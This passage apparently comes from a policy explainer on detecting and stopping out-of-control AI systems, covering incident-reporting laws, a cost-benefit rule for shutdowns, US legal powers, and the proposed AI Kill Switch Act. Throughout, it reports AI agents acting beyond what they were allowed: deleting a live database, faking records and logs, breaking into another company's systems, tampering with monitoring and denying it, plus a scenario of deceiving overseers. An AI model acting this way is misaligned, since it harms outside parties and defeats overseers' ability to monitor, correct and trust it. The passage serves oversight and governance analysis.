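The paper also grades the overall situation from Level 0, with no signs anywhere, to Level 5, where controls have failed and harm is widespread. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments or two signs in the same system. The situation can reach Level 4 if there are three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm. Ritika Verma, one of the paper's three authors, explained the step from Level 3 to Level 4 differently in the Institute for Security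 and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), saying that it depends on whether the situation can, in theory, still be reversed.

The two tests can assign the same event different levels. One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The paper finds three signs plus concealment, enough for Level 4. It also calls the event isolated and quickly contained, so Verma's test would put it lower. The Hugging Face intrusion raises the same difficulty. The levels may help officials follow a trend, but a legislature that tied an emergency power to "Level 4" would first have to choose between the tests.

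### What developers must report

Since outsiders see so little, lawmakers have started to require developers to tell them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy, defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
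- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model materially contributes, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

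The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition with a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the amended version, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that an Illinois law also uses this definition. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would set its own trigger and reporting deadline.

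The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for these reports.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | The clock starts when the developer | Deadline for the first report |
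|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Applies to signatories | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

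The Hugging Face intrusion probably fell outside California's rules. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that didn't occur. Arnold and Llerena thought a case could be made for the fourth, because the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions in a test that wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The fourth category's hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". Outside investigators later published their finding that agents had faked parts of their own logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

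OpenAI's October disclosure may come closer to the fourth category, because the two agents tampered with monitoring during ordinary work rather than a test, and one later denied it. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on the same vague phrase about catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a report only after a developer has established that a model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has risen, although reports are meant to help people find out such things. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because a California report need only contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved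 internal use. A report containing only these details would omit, for example, how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long the developer took to notice.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable in general, but an autonomous break-in that nobody ordered is hardly routine. By November the state government itself was recommending wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature has not yet enacted the recommendations.

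### Deadlines in days, events in hours

OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had made the break-in reportable, the deadlines, counted from that day, would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California, all after the break-in was over.

If the clock had instead started with the alert of 27 June, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, eleven days before the break-in began. The EU code's would have been 2 July, and California's 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. So when the clock starts matters at least as much as the number of days. New York's "reasonable belief" standard can start it earlier than a standard requiring a firm conclusion, though staff who had judged the June alert harmless might not have met either one.

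Even the 24-hour deadline is long compared with how fast agents act. At one action every five seconds, the pace used in the example above, a single agent takes 17,280 actions in a day and 259,200 in 15 days. In the real case, the agents went from one machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. A report required by law will therefore seldom get agents stopped in time, unless the developer sends it well before the deadline.

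Reports can also warn other potential victims and help governments prepare for the next event. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is aimed mainly at helping governments prepare. According to the paper, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Arnold and Llerena would allow relaxed timelines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on containment. Where a full report would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. The notice is probably the more valuable half of this proposal. On 4 July OpenAI could not have told anyone about an attack on Hugging Face, but it could have reported in two sentences that agents had taken over an internal server.

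A report also has to reach someone who can use it. New York may share both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena think restrictions on sharing make little sense, since the federal government will take the lead when national security is at stake.

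### How sure is sure enough?

Whoever has the evidence must still decide whether it justifies a costly measure. A simple rule is to act when

**p × H × r > C**

Here p is the probability that control is lost, H is the harm if nobody does anything, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure. The expected loss is p × H without the measure and p × H × (1 − r) + C with it. The measure is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to the rule above. Acting is therefore justified when p is above a threshold of C ÷ (H × r).

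Suppose a shutdown costs $200 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion harm. The threshold for acting is then a 4% chance that the alarm is real ($200 million divided by $5 billion), so someone who is 95% sure that the alarm is false should still shut the system down.

| Measure and situation | C | H | r | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $200 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 4% |
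| Cutting the agents' internet access | $10 million | $10 billion | 0.3 | 0.33% |
| Full shutdown, with twice the harm at stake | $200 million | $20 billion | 0.5 | 2% |
| Full shutdown that prevents little of the harm | $200 million | $10 billion | 0.1 | 20% |
| Full shutdown, with twice the harm but little of it preventable | $200 million | $20 billion | 0.1 | 10% |

Cheap measures need very little evidence. In this example, cutting internet access is worthwhile once p reaches one in 300, or 0.33%. But the table's thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing, so they don't show which measure is best. A full shutdown prevents an extra fifth of the harm, worth p × $2 billion, and costs an extra $190 million, so it beats cutting internet access only when p is above 9.5%. Between 0.33% and 9.5%, it is better to cut internet access and keep investigating. In August, OpenAI also took a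 partial measure when it paused some internal work on its model Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026).

Delay changes the threshold too. If the harm at stake grows by $500 million an hour as agents reach more machines, a team that puts p at 3% has reason to wait at first, but should shut the system down after about seven hours even if it has learned nothing new. Strictly, a team that foresees this growth should count it from the start. Delay may also make the shutdown less effective, for instance if the agents have copied themselves elsewhere. In the last row of the table, the harm at stake has doubled, yet the threshold has risen from 4% to 10% because a shutdown would now prevent little of that harm. This is a strong reason to act before the agents spread.

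The rule has a serious weakness when H is enormous. If the harm were $10 trillion, the threshold for a full shutdown in this example would be 0.004%, or one chance in 25,000. There are always suspicions that faint, so following the rule would mean shutting the system down more or less permanently. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence either. The rule is more useful for deciding on cheap, reversible measures, and for replacing the question "Are we sure?", which nearly always leads people to wait, with "Is it more than 4% likely?", which often doesn't.

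### False alarms and ignored alarms

If losses of control are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one test run in 10,000 goes out of control, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 runs it raises about 101 alarms, of which 0.9 on average are real. After a single alarm, p is therefore about 0.9%. In the example above, that is too low to justify a full shutdown but more than enough to justify cutting internet access.

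If a second, equally reliable alarm comes from a source whose errors are unrelated to the first's, p rises to about 45%. Two alarms from the same monitor are much weaker evidence, because whatever caused one false alarm may cause another. The calculation only works if somebody puts the alarms together. OpenAI had four warnings between late May and 5 July, but restarted testing on 7 July before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the agents' messages. Each warning may have had an innocent explanation, but it is hard to believe that all four together left p below 1%.

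False alarms also do harm that C tends to omit, because staff who have answered a hundred of them are likely to answer the next one slowly. Stix and colleagues see a similar danger for the whole field, where vague definitions of loss of control could encourage people to raise the alarm over lesser events and so increase scepticism about the real threat. Better monitors help a great deal. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1%, a single alarm would raise p to about 8%, enough to justify a full shutdown rather than doing nothing.

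### Why a developer may stop or report late

A developer pays most of the cost of stopping its own system, but much of the harm from carrying on falls on other people. Suppose it expects to bear only a tenth of the $10 billion in harm. If it considers only its own interests, H is $1 billion, and its threshold for a full shutdown rises from 4% to 40%. At any probability between those figures, the public would want a shutdown that the developer would refuse. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation narrow the gap by making the developer bear more of the harm.

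Reporting has a similar problem because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation. If the reporting deadline runs from "discovery", a company has little reason to hurry its inquiry. If a company must pass on its risk assessments, it can benefit from doing fewer of them, unless the law sets a minimum. Confidentiality reduces these incentives, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. But other companies at risk may then hear nothing, and the public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027.

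A conscientious company may well report late because it wants to finish its investigation first. OpenAI said it held back its notice to the Australian government because it wanted to give a complete account, and its leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53. But the laws in California and New York already let developers amend a report after filing it, so a company doesn't need to wait until it has the full story.

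### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders placed within a company can also learn what a developer knows. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Mission Local, the company limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. Their report therefore revealed a lot about the agents but little about why people at OpenAI had let the tests continue.

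Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since made broader arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

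Assessors like these could see several signs that outsiders can't, including gaps in a model's reasoning and alarms that staff have dismissed. They also don't pay for a shutdown, so their threshold should be closer to the public's 4% than to the developer's 40%. But they are in a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for the government and have legal powers to demand records. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

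In an emergency, permission to call a government the same night matters more than a right to publish, because a report that appears weeks later, after redactions, can explain a failure but not stop it. If its contract allowed, an assessor could already use the California portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which accepts confidential incident reports from members of the public as well as developers. However, SB 53 requires the state to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's.

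California may eventually make outside assessment less dependent on invitations from companies. The governor recently signed one law setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The November recommendations would go further by making continuing third-party oversight mandatory from training to deployment. Legislators could also require assessors to report an emergency directly to the state, without first asking the company they are assessing.

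## Who can stop an AI system in the United States today?

No current federal law gives an American official a general power to shut down an AI system that is out of control. The companies that own the model, the machines and the building can act fastest, and without anyone's permission. An official who wants to force them to act has to go to court or use a power that Congress created for other purposes, such as regulating foreign trade or wartime production. In June 2026 the government used one of these powers, and Anthropic's two most advanced models went offline for nearly three weeks.

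### What companies can do without an order

A developer can stop inference on its own servers, cut off customers and cancel the credentials its agents use. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a whole family of research models this way on its own authority. If a model runs on rented machines, the cloud provider can suspend the account. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, allows this when a customer's use poses a security risk to anyone else. But frontier developers negotiate their own contracts and mostly keep the terms confidential. The data centre operator physically controls the building and can disconnect or switch off the machines inside.

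*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the possible responses to a rogue AI from the most precise to the bluntest. Private companies can notice the problem, disconnect the agent from networks and cancel its credentials, shut down the model, and then shut down the building. After that, someone has to compel internet carriers and exchanges to block the building's traffic. The last resort is to disconnect the building from the electrical grid.

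The paper also describes a case in which the private measures fail. A developer licenses its model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running agent. The firm has that control but sees nothing wrong. The only other private party in a position to act is the data centre operator, which probably knows the least about what its customer's machines are doing.

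This situation could arise through bad luck, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could also cause it by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it.

Even an operator that suspects a problem has reason to hesitate before disconnecting a customer, who may sue for breach of contract if the suspicion is wrong. Better contracts would help. A developer could insist on keeping an off switch when it licenses a model, and a data centre could reserve the right to suspend a customer at the developer's request. Customers who want privacy and reliable service would presumably resist both terms.

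### Powers written for other purposes

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that existing statutes could not together provide a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Stopping one system in an emergency is a narrower task, but several of the same statutes are the obvious candidates for it.

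| Power | Who holds it | What must be found first | Whom it binds | How fast | Does it reach a model running inside the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A national security ground, such as a risk of diversion to a foreign military-intelligence service | The company that receives the letter | Same day | Only foreigners' access to it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | A national emergency with a largely foreign source | Anyone under US jurisdiction, in dealings with a foreign interest | Quickly, once the president signs an order | Only where a foreign party is involved |
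| Defense Production Act, Title I | President, acting through six agencies | That the action promotes the national defence | US companies | Untested for this purpose | Perhaps, by redirecting the company's work or computers |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | A national emergency, or a state or threat of war for wired networks | Owners of the equipment | Immediately on paper, but untested | Perhaps |
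| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy Secretary, after the president declares an emergency | A grid security emergency | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | Immediately, without notice or hearing | Only through its power supply, and only to protect the grid |
| Court injunction | A judge, at the request of the government or an injured party | A plausible legal claim and a risk of irreparable harm | The parties and those acting with them | Hours to days for a temporary order | Yes |

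The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the president's usual tool for sanctions. By LawAI's count, it was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act by 2024. It lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An agent that a Californian company built and runs in Texas for American customers falls outside the act, however dangerous it is. The act is more useful if a foreign government steals the weights or the agent rents servers abroad. Even then, the act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and lawyers don't know whether model weights count as either.

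President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on IEEPA for a proposed rule that would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers training powerful models. The rule might have helped officials find a system, but it would not have stopped one. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

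The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, applies directly to domestic companies. Under Title I, the president can require a firm to put certain contracts first, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory order a developer to prioritise work other than a dangerous model. Officials used the power to prioritise contracts to get masks and ventilators made during the Covid-19 pandemic, but no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The extension of the act that LawAI examined ran to September 2025, so an order today would depend on what Congress has passed since.

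Two less dramatic parts of the act may be more useful in an emergency. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, which could include where a model is running and who has copies. Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so rival developers and cloud companies with such an agreement already in place could plan a joint response.

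Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which LawAI cites by its US Code number, § 606(c), comes closest to the popular idea of an internet kill switch. In a national emergency, the president may close or take over any device that emits radio waves and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress had in mind enemy aircraft following a radio signal. LawAI thinks the definition could arguably cover most servers and data centres, but considers the power unlikely to be used because it is unclear whether a court would agree. A neighbouring paragraph covers wired communication, which fits the internet better, but the president must first proclaim a state or threat of war. Closing a data centre's connections would also leave its machines running.

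### The grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can issue orders for up to 15 days at a time, but only to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The emergency must involve a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that threatens critical electric infrastructure.

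So an agent attacking power companies might qualify, but one emptying bank accounts would not. The statute also requires a computer attack to be a "malicious act," and it is not clear that an agent commits one when no person told it to attack.

The Energy Department has an older power, under section 202(c) of the same act, for shortages and similar emergencies. Officials mostly use it to keep electricity flowing. In May 2025, the department ordered a Michigan utility not to retire its J.H. Campbell power plant as planned, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal order in October let a distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary. The government can therefore take a data centre off the grid in some circumstances, but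 it assumes that the centre's own supply will keep the machines running.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly. They also cover physical obstacles, but the lack of legal authority alone would probably defeat an order in the first few hours. In a true catastrophe, an official could ignore the law and a utility might go along. The paper focuses more on a moderately dangerous system on known machines, where people would still consult lawyers before acting.

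### Courts

If a company refuses to act, the courts are the realistic route, according to the same paper. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that serious, irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time. It can name a particular machine or account, which makes it more precise than anything the emergency statutes offer.

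The government has used this against software before. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers that criminals used to steal banking details. A judge in Connecticut let the government replace the servers controlling the network and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the program. But Coreflood had been around for nearly a decade, and investigators could choose when to act. They might not have that time with an AI agent. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) argues that a court-ordered disconnection could take long enough for an agent to copy itself.

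Applicants also need a legal claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but it mostly requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks in by itself. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair practices that are likely to injure consumers. Some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data, but only at the end of a long case.

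An injunction normally binds the parties to a suit and anyone acting with them. A data centre operator that has done nothing wrong may be neither, so the government would have to name it in the suit or rely on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. The Supreme Court upheld such an order in 1977, when the FBI wanted a telephone company's help in recording the numbers that gambling suspects dialled. The government could draft most of the paperwork in advance and arrange for a judge to be on call, so that its lawyers would not have to work out whom to sue during an emergency.

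### Two models go offline

In June 2026 the government bypassed the courts and used export controls. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, with no public rule-making. In August 2022 Commerce used one to stop Nvidia, the chip maker, from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

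Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of receipt as 5:21 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or another model, Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

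The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Doing so would give a user the models' full ability to find unknown security holes and write programs to exploit them.

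Anthropic described a much milder problem. It said the government had given it only spoken evidence of one narrow technique, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, a demonstration of the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Under the rule for acting given earlier, the company was arguing that *r* was close to zero, because a shutdown prevents little harm if attackers can use another model instead. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

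The controls came off in stages:

- On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.
- On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline.
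- On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means an item reaching someone who should not have it. He did not say what had changed since 12 June.

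### Trade law as an off switch

The directive worked quickly, and a government without a proper shutdown power will be tempted to issue another. But its speed depended on Anthropic, which ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to comply the same evening while objecting in public. A directive would have done little to stop a model that anyone can download, because the export rules generally exempt software that its maker has published without restrictions.

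The legal basis was also weak. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying these grounds to foreigners from every country. Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

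A more basic problem is that export law controls who gets a technology, not whether it keeps running. The letter restricted access by nationality, so Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept both models running, and no one would have been required to stop an agent that was out of control on the company's servers. The shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. If it had been able to, Fable 5 would have stayed online for Americans.

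The secrecy also did damage. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it is unclear why Commerce chose Anthropic over its competitors. Some people suspected retaliation, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. That suspicion may be unfair, but officials cannot easily answer it without giving their reasons. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Although this position suits a company that has just had a product recalled, it is reasonable.

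### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers would have little means of contesting the government's answer, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

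The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company called this a short-term step and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

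Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August that the result is effectively a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a developer that has seen a competitor's models forced offline will treat the next request as an order. In October, in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) added that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who may see it. He worries about favouritism, since a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back its rival's. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

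The president's opponents share this complaint with at least one think tank on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order in June as setting up involuntary licensing in practice.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and the White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a measure to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defence. The administration's position is legally correct. Another article in Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute, and that a compulsory permit would need one.

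Conner's description of how companies now behave is still persuasive, although it rests on one forced withdrawal and one delay that a company accepted. An export licence is also a kind of permit, and Commerce required one for 18 days under an existing statute.

For emergencies, a bigger limitation is that the framework covers a model's release and gives officials no way to stop copies a developer is already running. The Hugging Face intrusion began three days after the reported approval of GPT-5.6.

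## What new shutdown powers have been proposed in the United States?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would require AI developers to maintain an off switch. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also let a federal official order a company to use its switch. California's government has recommended a shutdown power of its own, but none of these proposals is law.

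Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it in the next Congress from a stronger position, because House Democrats will control the chamber's agenda and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

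### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has one test for the system and another for the company. The computing power used to develop the system must be an amount that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, that is 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about twelve weeks.

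The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

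If "such technology" means one particular model, the revenue test would exclude any model launched in 2026 until 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025. That would leave out models as new as Anthropic's Fable 5, which was three days old when the Commerce Department forced it offline. A court would probably prefer to count a company's frontier models together, but the wording allows either reading. The cost test could also exclude more systems over time, because as cloud computing gets cheaper, the cost of an existing model's computing power may drop below $100 million.

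The Homeland Security secretary could fix both problems, because the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary must consider factors including the burden on small businesses, the national-security capabilities at stake and how developers release their models' weights. This flexibility is useful in a fast-changing field, but it would also let an administration greatly widen the law, or narrow it until it covered almost nobody, without going back to Congress.

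The Act mostly would not cover models that anyone can download. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview, published by his office, that the bill as written does not affect them. It also excludes data centre operators and utilities, unless they sell access to frontier models themselves, as the largest cloud companies do. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized firm runs a modified model in rented space, and it probably earns too little for the Act to cover it. The developer earns enough but can't control the agent, so the secretary would have nobody useful to give an order to.

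### What companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Shutting down can't mean deleting the model, since a company under an order must preserve the weights and the system's activity data.

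The secretary must also consider requiring milder measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk, but can decide to leave them out. A company could slow the system, reduce its computing power or disable one capability. It could also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter a great deal to a hospital.

The bill does not require a company to test its off switch before an emergency, though the rules could add this. It also does not count a breach as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This exception might well cover a switch that failed during an emergency. Congress could address both problems by requiring regular drills and excluding emergency orders from the 30-day allowance.

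### The four kinds of covered incident

The secretary may issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside testing:

- **Resisting shutdown:** the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- **Serious harm:** the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
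- **Concealment:** the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The harm threshold is much lower than in California's SB 53. The other three categories require no harm at all.

The bill's loss-of-control category is very broad. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. But the general definition could also cover a coding agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to pass a test. Neither RAND nor the International AI Safety Report would call that a loss of control.

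### Can an order prevent an incident?

The secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so an order can't prevent the first incident. It can still prevent a disaster, because an agent hiding its actions from a monitor counts as a covered incident even if the agent has done no damage yet.

The power does not help when the harm itself is the first sign of trouble, or when officials know only that a system is dangerous. By contrast, the attorney general may sue over a violation that is "about to occur", and the milder measures described above are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident. A judge who compared these parts of the bill would probably conclude that the drafters deliberately excluded imminent incidents from the order power.

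Adding "or is about to occur" to that power would be easy. But an official could then shut down a company's main product based on a prediction, and the bill currently has too few safeguards for that.

### The cases the bill was meant for

Rep. Ted Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 shutdown, but as drafted it may not cover either.

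Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation". Someone could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents reached the internet, because the environment was no longer controlled.

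However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The phrase presumably includes tests that lack a feature of red-teaming, such as a controlled environment. A test with set tasks and scores, like the one OpenAI was running, still seems structured when its containment fails.

The more sensible reading is that the bill would cover the break-in, because the agents acted on Hugging Face's servers, which were never part of the test. But OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued otherwise, and officials would have had to settle the question quickly. The bill could avoid this dispute by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

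The Act may also not cover either model. It covers companies only for technology they offer to others, and OpenAI never meant to release one of the two. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no sales in 2025, so the narrow reading of the revenue test would exclude it.

The timing may explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

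In the Fable 5 case, the reported worry was that hackers might misuse the model. None of the four categories clearly covers such misuse unless the model goes on to cause serious harm. Even under the Act, Commerce might therefore have had to rely on export law, which Lieu's office describes as an awkward tool.

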